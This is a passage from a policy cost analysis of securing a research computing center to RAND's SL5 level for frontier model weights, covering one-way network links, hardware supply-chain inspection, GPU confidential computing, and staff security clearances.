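Thiergart's 2025 talk *Security*, which predates the SL5 draft, listed as an open question whether anyone could keep running models at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 4, 2026) says this is possible in a building designed only for that purpose. The design covers only inference, so the center receives a finished model and runs it.

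RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. The idea is old in government computing. An older Naval Research Laboratory report describes using one-way links to copy data from less classified systems into more classified ones, so the latter could receive new data without leaking anything back over the same link.

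An inference center also needs an outbound path for the model's answers. A second diode pointing outward would let them leave without allowing an attacker to send commands back through it. The outbound limit would apply to this link.

Diodes control only the direction in which data travels. *Into the Breach*, published by OPSWAT, which sells security equipment, points out that a malicious file passes through a diode as easily as a harmless one. The center would therefore still need the staging area.

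RAND also calls for formal verification of the rules the separated parts use to communicate, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does what its specification requires. Such proofs are practical mainly for small, simple designs, which is one reason to remove every feature the center doesn't need. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study of weight security, wants the US government to fund verification methods that organizations without specialists could use. A university that built its own version today would need specialists.

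RAND claims that such a center "can be implemented today using proven technologies". That is much more optimistic than its 2024 judgment that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo likewise writes that no existing facility or plan can both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The two views are compatible if the emphasis is on "fully use", because RAND's design greatly limits use through limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and suggests starting with detailed design and prototypes. It therefore probably means that the parts exist, which is weaker evidence than a finished center that has survived an attack.

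Comer and Young (2026) describe in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* how a team might arrive at such a design. They first defined the losses that the center must prevent, then repeatedly removed steps and features it did not need. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and restricted physical deliveries. It also tolerates delays and runs only intermittently. Comer and Young's slides from March show similar choices.

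Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". Research centers are among the most general-purpose computing facilities, which suggests that retrofitting one would bring limited benefit. Fixed software would also rule out most interpretability research, since each new study needs new code. RAND's design would let outsiders query a model in a very secure building, which is less useful than letting them examine its internals.

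### Equipment and labor

Every price and quantity in this table is an assumption. The development systems are a small copy of the main machine. They run open models on the ordinary network, outside the secured 20,000 square feet. Researchers can debug their programs on them before submitting the programs for review.

| Item | Assumed quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-way links | 4, including spares, at $100,000 | $0.4 million |
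| Outbound limiters | 2, including a spare, at $250,000 | $0.5 million |
| Screening servers | 3 at $300,000 | $0.9 million |
| Development servers | 20 at $300,000 | $6.0 million |
| Duplicate storage | 5 petabytes at $200,000 | $1.0 million |
| Engineering labor | 10 people for 2 years at $300,000 a year | $6.0 million |
| Total | | $14.8 million |

The network would therefore cost $14.8 million, a little under half the $32 million for securing the room. If the assumed prices are all too high or all too low by up to a factor of two, the network could cost anywhere from $7.4 million to $29.6 million.

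The specialized security devices, the links and limiters, are the smallest part of the cost, at 6 percent of the total. Development servers and engineering labor account for 81 percent, so a center that wants a better estimate should first work out how many engineers it needs.

A second site would need two encryptors at each end of the link, or eight in total with a complete set of spares. At an assumed $50,000 each, they would cost $400,000. This excludes the protected conduit, which could cost more than the encryptors if the sites are far apart.

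The engineering estimate assumes that the center assembles existing products. Designing and formally verifying its own components would add $12 million, assuming 40 more person-years at the same salary. Several centers could split that cost by sharing a design, but any flaw in the design would then affect all of them.

The center also needs people to test code, sign it and review incoming data. Six people at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. If they work inside the secure area, they take up six of the 40 places.

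### Lost research use

If the example facility had 400 users before the upgrade and half of the 40 places go to people who operate the center, only 20 researchers could work directly with the machine. The other 380 would lose their logins. They could still use the development servers and submit programs for someone else to run inside, but they could not log in to investigate a surprising result.

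Traveling to the center would help only some of them. Visitors without one of the 40 places would need an escort, and many could not practically come often. Thiergart said in her talk that it would be extremely hard to get AI engineers to move to a data center in the desert. University researchers, who have teaching duties and colleagues elsewhere, would probably be no easier to move.

The researchers who keep their access would also work more slowly. A study that needs 40 versions of a program, at eight versions a day, takes five working days on an open machine. If each version waits two days for testing and signing, the same study takes 85 working days. If researchers can debug 30 of the versions on the development servers, only ten need approval and the study takes 25 days, five times as long as on the open machine. The development servers are expensive, but without them much of the work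 might not be worth attempting.

These figures measure elapsed time, and researchers can do other work while they wait. But someone who waits two days for each answer is likely to try fewer ideas. Similarly, Thiergart thought that separating information as strictly as secret government programs typically do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in companies.

The lost computing time is easier to price. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the value assumed earlier for a shutdown, 4,000 accelerators running all year are worth $70.1 million, so each 10-percentage-point fall in usage costs $7.0 million a year. If slow approvals and fewer users reduced usage from 80 percent to 50 percent, the center would lose $21.0 million a year, more than the $14.8 million cost of the whole network. These figures cover only the rental price of the computing time, not the value of the lost research.

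Faster reviews could recover some of this. If approval took a quarter of a day instead of two days, the study with ten submissions would take 7.5 working days instead of 25. Doubling the review team would cost another $1.5 million a year and would pay for itself if it raised useful running time by just over 2 percentage points. But hurried reviewers might miss something, and one miss is enough for an attacker who has recruited a researcher.

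The center could also air-gap only part of the machine. Assuming each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of usable memory, one copy of the 1-terabyte model needs ten accelerators, which takes two servers. An enclave of 50 servers could therefore run 25 copies at once. The other 450 servers would stay on the ordinary network, in a separate hall, for everyone else. The same 30-point fall in usage would then cost $2.1 million a year instead of $21.0 million, and the secure room could be much smaller. Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, so a center that planned to do much fine-tuning would need a larger enclave.

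## Checking the hardware supply chain

Both the shielded room and the isolated network depend on equipment that outside companies design, build and ship. A state that alters a server before delivery can get a compromised machine into the center without breaking in. Checking suppliers and inspecting deliveries would cost a few million dollars. The center's accelerators may also lack security features that SL5 requires, and replacing them all would cost several times as much as the room and the network combined.

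### Where a state could tamper with equipment

A spy at a chip company could add a weakness to a design, and every copy of the chip would have it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware, is easier to change than a chip. On an accelerator, it also enforces the other protections, so altered firmware could switch them off. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets technicians manage the machine remotely. This controller has its own network interface and can give full access to the server, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

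Anyone left alone with a server for an hour during shipping could open it and add a component. Attackers could also alter cables, cooling and power systems before installation, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based partly on input from 21 security experts. The risk continues after installation because technicians bring in replacement parts and firmware updates for as long as the server runs.

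An attacker who wants only the weights at one research center has good reason to tamper with hardware during shipping or maintenance. A device added during shipping can go to a single buyer, whereas a flaw in a chip's design reaches every customer, any of whom might discover it. The center's own inspections also have the best chance of catching tampering during shipping or maintenance.

### Suppliers, seals and firmware

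The SL5 draft refers to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to managing supply-chain risk, for most of its hardware supply-chain rules. As Thiergart and colleagues apply it, the center keeps an inventory of its suppliers, what each one provides and how critical it is. It buys from bidders and manufacturers on approved lists and keeps assessing them after the purchase. Its contracts require suppliers to pass the security requirements on to their subcontractors, and the checks extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. The center also has more than one source for critical parts where the market allows.

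A university can write the inventory, but it will struggle to identify the subcontractors. It usually buys from a server maker or a reseller, and a customer buying 500 servers has little power to make that company reveal who supplied its suppliers. The US government's Trusted Foundry program could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they have government contracts. Nevo wants the government to map the supply chain for AI hardware, including shipping routes and the points where tampering could occur. He also wants it to consider lists of trusted suppliers, which a research center could use but could not compile itself.

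Tamper-evident shipping means sealing each crate so that opening it leaves a mark. Since a state may be able to copy a seal, the manufacturer can also photograph the seals and circuit boards and send the pictures separately for staff at the center to compare with what arrives. Under the NIST guidance in the SL5 draft, changes in packaging, specifications or factory location are reasons for an inspection.

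Firmware checks rely partly on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record of the software it loaded. The center compares this record with the manufacturer's reference values before giving the machine any secrets. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each GPU signs its record with a private key fused into the chip at the factory. Attestation can reveal firmware that someone changed in transit, but it offers no protection if the attacker works at the manufacturer and can get malicious firmware signed. Network cards and power supplies may have their own firmware, which the center has to check separately.

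Thiergart and colleagues call for physically inspecting critical hardware, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before it enters use and periodically afterward.

### Inspecting 50 servers or all 500

If one of the example facility's 500 servers contains a hidden device, a random sample of 50 has a 10 percent chance of including it. If several servers are tampered with, the chance of missing all of them is (450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) and so on, with one factor for each tampered server. The table shows the chance of including at least one tampered server.

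| Tampered servers | Inspect 50 | Inspect 250 | Inspect all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 88% | More than 99.9% | 100% |

Inspecting a sample of servers works well against an attacker who alters many of them, but a state-level attacker may need to alter only one. At the 100 gigabytes per accelerator assumed earlier, one server's eight accelerators can hold 800 gigabytes, or 80 percent of a 1-terabyte model. A device planted in that server would still have to get the data out of the building, but it could store the data until a technician removed the device as faulty.

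Even if the sample includes the tampered server, the test may miss the device. The chance of finding it is the chance of inspecting that server multiplied by the chance that the test recognizes the tampering. If a test recognizes half of all hidden devices, inspecting 50 of 500 servers finds a single tampered one 5 percent of the time, and inspecting all 500 finds it 50 percent of the time. Extra tampered servers may not improve those odds much if they all contain the same device, because a test that misses it once will probably miss it every time.

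An X-ray can show an extra component on a circuit board, but it probably won't reveal a small change inside a chip. Comparing a server with a reference machine finds only differences between the two, so it misses any change the factory made to every unit.

Sampling is more useful for checking features that every chip of a model should have. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a sample of accelerators to be tested before acceptance, to confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a few chips can reveal a defect common to all 4,000, but it cannot show whether someone opened one particular server in a warehouse.

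### What a full inspection would cost

The estimate below assumes 16 hours of work per server: 2 to check the packaging and seals, 5 to open the server and examine its boards, 5 to read and compare firmware, and 4 for electrical and accelerator tests. Labor costs $150 an hour, based on the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer and a 2,000-hour work year. The laboratory prices and the $400,000 price of a new server are also assumptions. A real budget would need quotes from a laboratory that can handle hardware at this level of secrecy.

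| Item | Assumed quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection labor | 500 servers, 16 hours each, at $150 an hour | $1.2 million |
| X-ray imaging | 500 servers at $2,000 | $1.0 million |
| Laboratory teardown | 10 accelerators at $50,000 | $0.5 million |
| Replacing the dismantled accelerators | 10 at $50,000 | $0.5 million |
| Reference servers | 2 at $400,000 | $0.8 million |
| Total | | $4.0 million |

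The total is $8,000 per server, or 2 percent of the assumed price of a new server. Each additional hour of inspection per server would add $75,000. The estimate excludes storage, network switches and the building's power equipment.

Delay could cost much more than the inspection. Eight inspectors would need six months for the 8,000 hours of work. If all the servers arrive together and each enters service after it passes, the average server waits three months. At the $70.1 million a year estimated earlier for the whole machine's computing time, that wait costs $17.5 million. With 32 inspectors, the work takes six weeks and the wait costs $4.4 million, while the labor bill stays the same. A center would therefore want a large team for a short time, or staggered deliveries. It may be difficult to find 32 trustworthy people with the right skills for six weeks.

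Repeat inspections are cheaper because the center already has its reference machines. Labor and X-rays cost $4,400 per server, so inspecting 50 servers a year costs $220,000. If the center chooses a fresh random sample each year, each server has a 41 percent chance of at least one repeat inspection in five years. Excluding servers that have already had a repeat inspection raises the chance to 50 percent, but an insider would then know which servers are safe to tamper with.

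### What current accelerators protect

The SL5 draft requires accelerators to protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. An accelerator normally receives data and programs from a host, which is the server's main processor (CPU) and its software. Under the draft, the accelerator itself must control which parts of its memory the host can read, a feature called device-controlled memory isolation. It must also encrypt the data it exchanges with other accelerators. Because the weights must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, the draft also requires protection against physical tampering with the computing cores and memory.

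Commercial chips provide part of this through confidential computing, in which the hardware creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator and other software cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell, one of NVIDIA's recent chip generations. The CPU creates the protected area and extends it to the GPUs over encrypted links. A GPU releases its session keys only after it and the CPU both pass attestation.

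NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on GPUs with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the protected mode for eight Hopper GPUs leaves the NVLink connections between them unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed this encryption to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer system that fills a rack, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat.

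| SL5 requirement | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Not in the eight-GPU mode | Up to 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Memory isolation that does not depend on the CPU | No | No | Not established; the protected area includes the CPUs |
| Protection against sophisticated physical attacks | Excluded | Excluded | Not established |

The size of the protected group matters for the example facility because the 1-terabyte model takes up two eight-GPU servers. Traffic between the servers leaves the encrypted NVLink connections and crosses the ordinary server network, where the center would have to encrypt it by other means. By contrast, the model fits easily inside one 72-GPU rack.

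NVIDIA's threat model excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design should stop basic ones, such as a device that reads data passing between the CPU and GPU. Thiergart and colleagues write more broadly that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The difference changes little for SL5, since a state running a top-priority operation would use sophisticated methods.

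*TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses two physical attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both extract secrets from the trusted execution environments of CPUs and require someone to attach equipment to the machine. Fixing the underlying weakness requires changing the processor hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the same kind of CPU protection, so a weakness in it can also undermine trust in the GPUs.

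*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that chip designers have deliberately moved toward protected environments that barely slow the computer, even where this meant giving up resistance to physical attack. These designers leave physical security to the data center's operator. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded buildings are harder to attack physically. But guards would not catch a device that arrived inside a server, so a center that uses confidential computing still needs to inspect its hardware.

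Independent researchers also have trouble checking NVIDIA's claims. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's GPUs, reports that proprietary components make the system difficult to analyze. IAPS makes the same complaint about AI hardware in general and believes current products are probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. The GPU review also found that the protected mode secures bulk data but not always the information around it. For example, it encrypts the contents of certain messages between the CPU and the GPU but not the data that describes the message queue.

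NVIDIA reports that models run at up to 98 percent of normal speed in the protected mode. A 2 percent loss would cost the example facility $1.4 million a year in computing time, and "up to" implies that some workloads slow down more. The full protected mode also disables the hardware counters that programmers use to find out why their code is slow, because the counters could leak information. Researchers would have to diagnose slow code on the development servers instead.

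NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes another option, Confidential Bare-Metal, in which a model's owner controls and verifies dedicated servers in someone else's building. A developer could use it to place a model in a research center without trusting the center's administrators. But the developer would then control the machine on which outsiders study its model, which would weaken one of the reasons for using an independent center.

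### Why a research center cannot order a better chip

Thiergart and colleagues tell organizations to give chip companies their requirements while a chip is still at the architecture stage. Security features take years to develop and must be in the design before it goes to the factory.

A chipmaker has little commercial reason to redesign a product for one university, because a research center is a small customer. IAPS describes frontier AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, so the example facility's 4,000 would be at most a few percent of one cluster. NVIDIA is also working on a Japanese national installation with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, almost seven times the example facility's total.

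The center might have more influence through the developer whose model it hosts, since that company may buy far more chips and wants the same protection for its own sites. Several national laboratories could also agree on common requirements. Nevo proposes that the US government help chip companies adopt its anti-tamper technology, some of which the government has so far declined to share because it is sensitive. He also proposes public facilities for testing attacks on AI hardware. These would especially help research centers, which could not afford to repeat all the tests themselves.

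### Replacing machines that are already installed

NVIDIA GPUs older than Hopper have no confidential computing mode, and a software update cannot add one because the chips lack the necessary circuits. Hopper GPUs have the mode, but the links between them are not encrypted when eight work together. The server's CPU must also support confidential computing, so replacing only the GPUs may not be enough.

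Buyers usually negotiate the price of AI servers, so we have to assume a replacement cost. The earlier estimate used $300,000 for a development server. We use $400,000 for a current eight-accelerator server to allow for a newer chip. That is $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server.

| What the center replaces | At $300,000 per server | At $400,000 | At $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
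| All 500 servers | $150 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| A 50-server weight enclave | $15 million | $20 million | $25 million |

Replacing the whole machine at $400,000 per server would cost more than four times the $46.8 million estimated for the secure room and the network. Replacing only a 50-server enclave would cost a tenth as much, which is the strongest financial argument for keeping the enclave small.

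Research centers replace their computers every few years anyway, so not all of the $200 million is a cost of security. Suppose the old servers cost $300,000 each and would normally last five years. Retiring all 500 after two years wastes three-fifths of their $150 million price, or $90 million. The center can avoid that loss by waiting until the servers are due for replacement. It could also keep 20 of them as development machines, which would save the $6.0 million budgeted for such machines in the network estimate.

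Switching to the newest hardware would also be complicated because each rack would produce more heat. NVIDIA reports that its Vera Rubin systems are in full production and shipping. The example facility would need 56 of the 72-GPU racks to replace its 4,000 accelerators. Even if the total computing load stayed at 5 megawatts, each rack would produce about 89 kilowatts of heat, more than twice the 40 kilowatts assumed earlier for a shielded rack.

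The new machines would also fall short of the SL5 draft. A center that replaces its servers now gets encrypted links, but may have to replace the servers again when chips with independent memory isolation and stronger tamper protection appear. If it waits, it has to keep the most valuable weights out of the building until then or accept weaker protection. For most centers, replacing a small enclave first seems better, because it would waste less money if the new servers had to be replaced again.

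### Power and cooling equipment from China

Transformers, generators, backup batteries and chillers can stand outside the secure area and need no connection to the weights. The main risk from tampering with them is a shutdown of the center. Tampering could also help an attacker read information from the power lines, but the secure room's filters reduce that risk.

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone found that many critical data center components come mostly or exclusively from China and that many have back orders of several years. Gladstone expects delivery times for Chinese-made generators and transformers to grow longer as China keeps more of them for its own data centers. Perrigo does not give delivery times for each type of equipment.

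Gladstone also claims that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. A shutdown of that length at the example facility would waste $35 million to $70 million of computing time.

Replacing every piece of Chinese-made equipment could be very expensive. A complete replacement of power and cooling equipment would cost $25 million, assuming $5 million per megawatt, and delivery might take years. Avoiding Chinese brands would not eliminate the risk, because products from other countries can contain Chinese parts, and IAPS warns that equipment made outside China may also be vulnerable.

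A cheaper plan starts with the electronic controllers, which offer more places to hide malicious code than a transformer's metal core and windings. The center can replace the controllers it trusts least and keep the rest off both the SL5 network and the internet. It can also store spares for the parts that take longest to replace, though because of the back orders it would have to order them well before it needs them. At an assumed $2 million, a set of spares would cost about as much as ten days of lost computing time. Nevo suggests that the government consider a strategic reserve of critical AI components, similar to the US oil reserve. A small center could draw on such a reserve instead of buying every spare itself.

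## Hiring and clearing the staff

A technician left alone with a running server can tamper with it as easily as a spy in a warehouse can, and the delivery inspection won't catch it because it has already taken place. The center has to vet everyone with access and make sure nobody works alone. Background checks are cheap. Most of the cost comes from employing enough people to staff the building day and night and paying them while they wait for clearances.

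### From application to clearance

Top Secret is the clearance that matches RAND's SL5 benchmark. The process of getting and keeping one has four phases, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In the first phase, initiation, a sponsoring agency has agreed that the job requires a clearance, and the applicant gives fingerprints and fills in a long form about their life, including past addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators send back forms with errors or missing fingerprints. They rejected 2.9 percent of cases between April and June 2026, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming government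 vetting. At that rate, a center that submits 40 applications should expect about one rejection.

Investigators then search records and interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of these investigations and reports that it makes 85 percent of all federal clearance decisions (DCSA, 2025).

In adjudication, an official weighs what the investigators found and decides whether the person is eligible for a clearance. Top Secret eligibility alone does not admit someone to a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). The Performance Accountability Council's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* lists access to Sensitive Compartmented Information as a supplement to the clearance, so if a center had a government-accredited SCIF, the staff who work in it would need that approval too.

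After the decision, the person enters continuous vetting. Computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person holds the clearance, and an alert can lead to a new investigation. This has replaced reinvestigations every few years, most of which DCSA stopped offering at the end of June 2026.

### The official prices

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. The price list for the year, DCSA (2025), keeps the fiscal 2026 rates for investigations.

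| Service | Agencies outside Defense | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret investigation | $5,890 | $6,240, including adjudication |
| Top Secret investigation, priority | $6,361 | $6,739, including adjudication |
| Continuous vetting, per person per year | $83.40 | $94.80 |

At the non-Defense price, 40 investigations cost $235,600. Continuous vetting for 40 people adds $3,336 a year. If every applicant needed overseas checks, at $990 each, the total would rise by $39,600. DCSA is introducing a new type of investigation that costs $6,000 and includes the usual extra charges, so 40 would cost $240,000.

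The price has risen 33 percent in two years. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists $4,435 for fiscal 2024, $5,355 for 2025 and $5,890 for 2026. DCSA had expected to raise its rates another 10 percent for 2027 but says it found enough savings to avoid the increase. Even if the price doubled, the fees would total less than half a million dollars.

A university cannot order an investigation directly, because DCSA bills federal agencies under interagency agreements. The center's contract with its sponsoring agency would determine whether the agency passes on the fee.

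### How long a clearance takes

Published waiting times range from about two to eight months, partly because they measure different things. A figure may cover only the investigation or the whole process from the start of the application to the final decision, which officials call "end to end". It may average every case or leave out the slowest 10 percent, and it may cover the whole government or only industry, meaning the employees of Defense Department contractors. All the figures below are for initial Top Secret cases or the equivalent "high risk" category.

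| What the figure covers | Whose cases | Cases counted | Period | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only | DCSA | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 67 |
| Investigation only | DCSA | All | April–June 2026 | 82 |
| Investigation only | Industry | All | Reported September 2026 | 97 |
| End to end | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 205 |
| End to end | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 |
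| End to end | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 146 (projected) |
| End to end | Industry | All | Reported September 2026 | 243 |

The government-wide figures come from the Performance Accountability Council, whose target for the whole process is 75 days. The industry figures come from a DCSA presentation covered by ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers. The 243 days consist of 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication, so more than half of the wait comes after the investigation.

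The fall from 205 to 148 days is progress on a single measure. It is consistent with the 243-day figure, which includes the slowest cases and covers only contractors. ClearanceJobs similarly warns against comparing the new all-case average with older figures for the fastest 90 percent.

A university that works under a defense contract should plan with the industry average. Staff at national laboratories often get their clearances through the Department of Energy, so the government-wide figures may fit them better.

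The slowest investigations can delay a small center. If the fastest 90 percent of investigations average 67 days and all of them average 82, the slowest tenth must average (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1, or about 217 days. If the example facility's 40 staff are typical applicants, four of them would fall into that group. A team of ten has a 65 percent chance of including at least one such person, so a center that needs a full team before it can open would often have to wait for that person. Researchers with foreign relatives or long periods abroad may also take longer to clear, since investigators have more to check.

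Waits could grow again because more cases are pending. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* lists more than 152,000 pending DCSA cases in April to June 2026, up from 98,000 in January. The Council's main report for the same quarter gives 121,000, which is still an increase. Part of the growth comes from continuous vetting, because investigators have to follow up on its alerts.

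### GAO's criticism of the data

GAO examined clearance data from seven agencies for April to June 2024 and found more than 60 percent of it unreliable. It found that 86 percent of the timeliness data was inaccurate and a third was wrong by 20 percent or more. Most of these errors came from a calculation method that did not follow the intelligence director's guidance and that affected 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government. As a result, much of what agencies told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait for a clearance.

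Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward, so this error should not affect the figures in the table. But GAO also found that the intelligence director's office had no adequate process for checking the data agencies submit, and other errors may remain. Adding 20 percent to the industry average as a precaution gives 292 days.

The Performance Accountability Council's recent reports also differ. Its report for January to March 2026 gave 57 days as the average Top Secret investigation time for the fastest 90 percent of cases. Its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter and measure. The lower number may cover only the end of the quarter, but a center that planned around it would have expected results a month too early.

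GAO also found that the average time for an initial Top Secret clearance rose from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The improvement is therefore only a few quarters old, and a center that plans to hire in 2027 should not assume it will last.

### Two people at every post

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for sensitive access or operations. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the top private vetting level to be present in a Red Zone at all times. They also require two people to approve certain commands, especially those that involve the weights or the keys that protect them. At least one of the two must be a custodian, the draft's term for someone trusted with the weights. The center can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

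Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time employee has 2,080 paid hours, and about 1,800 remain if leave, holidays, sickness and training take up 35 days. A one-person post therefore needs 4.9 employees, and a two-person post needs about ten. The example facility has three two-person posts.

| Group | People | Hours covered |
|---|---|---|
| Data-hall operators | 10 | Two on duty at all times |
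| Monitoring analysts | 10 | Two on duty at all times |
| Guards | 10 | Two on duty at all times |
| Engineers and security officers | 10 | Mainly working hours |
| Total | 40 | |

This plan leaves only 480 spare hours a year, because ten people supply 18,000 hours and a two-person post uses 17,520. If one person resigns and the replacement needs 243 days to get a clearance, the other nine must each work almost three extra hours a week until then. With two vacancies, the remaining eight would each work more than seven.

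An unresolved vetting alert could have a similar effect. Contractors told DCSA that they have no reliable timeline for resolving alerts, and that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new program. If a center kept someone with an open alert out of the data hall, it would have to cover that person's shifts for an unknown period.

The 40 places also include no researchers. The estimate of lost research use assumed that researchers would get half of the places, but the posts that need staff around the clock have taken those 20. Clearing 20 researchers as well would add $117,800 in fees and bring the total to 60 people, which is more than the "low tens" that the stricter experts RAND interviewed would accept.

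A center could free some places instead. If the hall needs operators only 40 hours a week, a two-person post takes 4,160 hours a year, which three people could cover instead of ten. The two overnight analysts would keep the Red Zone staffed. Stationing the guards outside the secure area would free another ten places, though someone with the top vetting level would have to escort them when they answered an alarm inside. Together these changes would make room for 17 researchers. The center would still need to vet the guards, since a bribed guard could let an intruder reach the door.

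Escorting visitors also takes staff time. If each visitor needs a separate escort, five visiting researchers who each spend 40 hours a week in the building would require 10,400 escort hours a year, the working time of almost six people.

### What the two-person rule can stop

The two-person rule makes theft harder for an insider who acts alone, as long as the other person is paying attention and understands the work. A guard may not notice that an engineer is copying the wrong file, so it is better to pair the engineer with someone who has similar training.

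Requiring two people to approve each command does much less against an attacker who recruits two people. NIST's catalog suggests rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to build the trust they would need to conspire. But rotation also brings recruits together eventually. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs. With three shifts a day, each staffed by a random pair, any two particular people work together about once every 15 days. An attacker willing to spend years on an operation can easily wait that long. With fixed pairs, two people recruited at random would have only a one in nine chance of working together, although an attacker who knew the schedule could recruit both members of a pair.

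The center could require approval from two people in different groups, such as an operator and a security officer who report to different managers. An attacker would then need to know more about the organization to recruit a suitable pair. The extra burden on the center would be mostly delays.

### Paying people while they wait

As Jones argues in *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, investigation fees are a poor guide to the cost of clearing a workforce because an employer may have to pay new staff for months before they can do the job. The estimate here assumes an average cost of $200,000 a year per person, including salary, benefits, payroll taxes and overhead.

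Forty people at $200,000 each cost $8.0 million a year. Paying all of them through a 243-day wait costs $5.3 million ($8.0 million × 243 ÷ 365), about 23 times the investigation fees.

| Loaded cost per person | 146-day wait | 205-day wait | 243-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $2.4 million | $3.4 million | $4.0 million |
| $200,000 | $3.2 million | $4.5 million | $5.3 million |
| $250,000 | $4.0 million | $5.6 million | $6.7 million |
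| $300,000 | $4.8 million | $6.7 million | $8.0 million |

At $200,000 a year per person, each day of waiting costs $548. DCSA's priority service adds $471 to the price of a non-Defense investigation, so it would pay for itself if it saved one day.

The $5.3 million estimate is close to a worst case because it assumes that staff do nothing useful before their clearances come through. Engineers could prepare the development servers while they wait, and analysts could train on ordinary equipment. The center could also make job offers that take effect only when the clearance comes through, but good candidates may not wait eight months. Starting the clearance applications while builders are still working on the secure room would avoid much of the idle time after it opens.

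The government also lets many people start work before their vetting is finished, on a preliminary decision based on a clean application, fingerprints and quick record checks. The Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers going through vetting can start this way. Preliminary decisions for high-risk positions took an average of 24 days in April to June 2026, but this average is uncertain because only about half of agencies had supplied data in the most recent count. If all 40 staff could do useful work after 24 days, the cost of waiting would fall to about $0.5 million.

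Giving staff access to the weights before their full investigation is complete would be a bad way to save money, because a foreign intelligence service would presumably choose someone whose application looks clean. Staff with preliminary approval could work on the building's ordinary systems while they wait.

Hiring people who already have clearances avoids most of the wait. Within the Defense Department, accepting an existing clearance took an average of one day in early 2026 and two days in the following quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Jones therefore thinks hiring cleared staff is almost always cheaper. She has a commercial reason to say this, because she edits the blog of a site that recruits them, but on these figures she is right for at least the first few years. Avoiding a 243-day wait and the investigation fee saves about $139,000 per person. If a cleared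 hire costs $40,000 more each year (an assumed premium of 20 percent), that saving covers the premium for about three and a half years.

If 10 percent of the staff leave each year, the center needs four replacements. Hiring uncleared people and paying them while they wait for their clearances would cost about $556,000 a year.

### Cleared pay and university pay

The $8.0 million annual payroll assumes an average of $200,000 for each of 40 people, whose jobs differ widely. Six of the ten engineers and security officers would review code and data at $250,000 each, so the payroll already includes their $1.5 million. If the other four cost $300,000 each, as assumed earlier for engineers, the remaining 30 people cost an average of about $177,000. That may be too high for guards and too low for experienced analysts.

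Jones writes that cleared candidates command higher pay but does not say how much higher. A university would compete with defense contractors and AI companies for them, and its pay scale probably was not designed for that market. Assuming it normally pays a loaded $140,000 for comparable technical staff, cleared staff would cost $60,000 more per person, or $2.4 million more a year for 40 people. Each $10,000 change in that difference changes the annual cost by $400,000.

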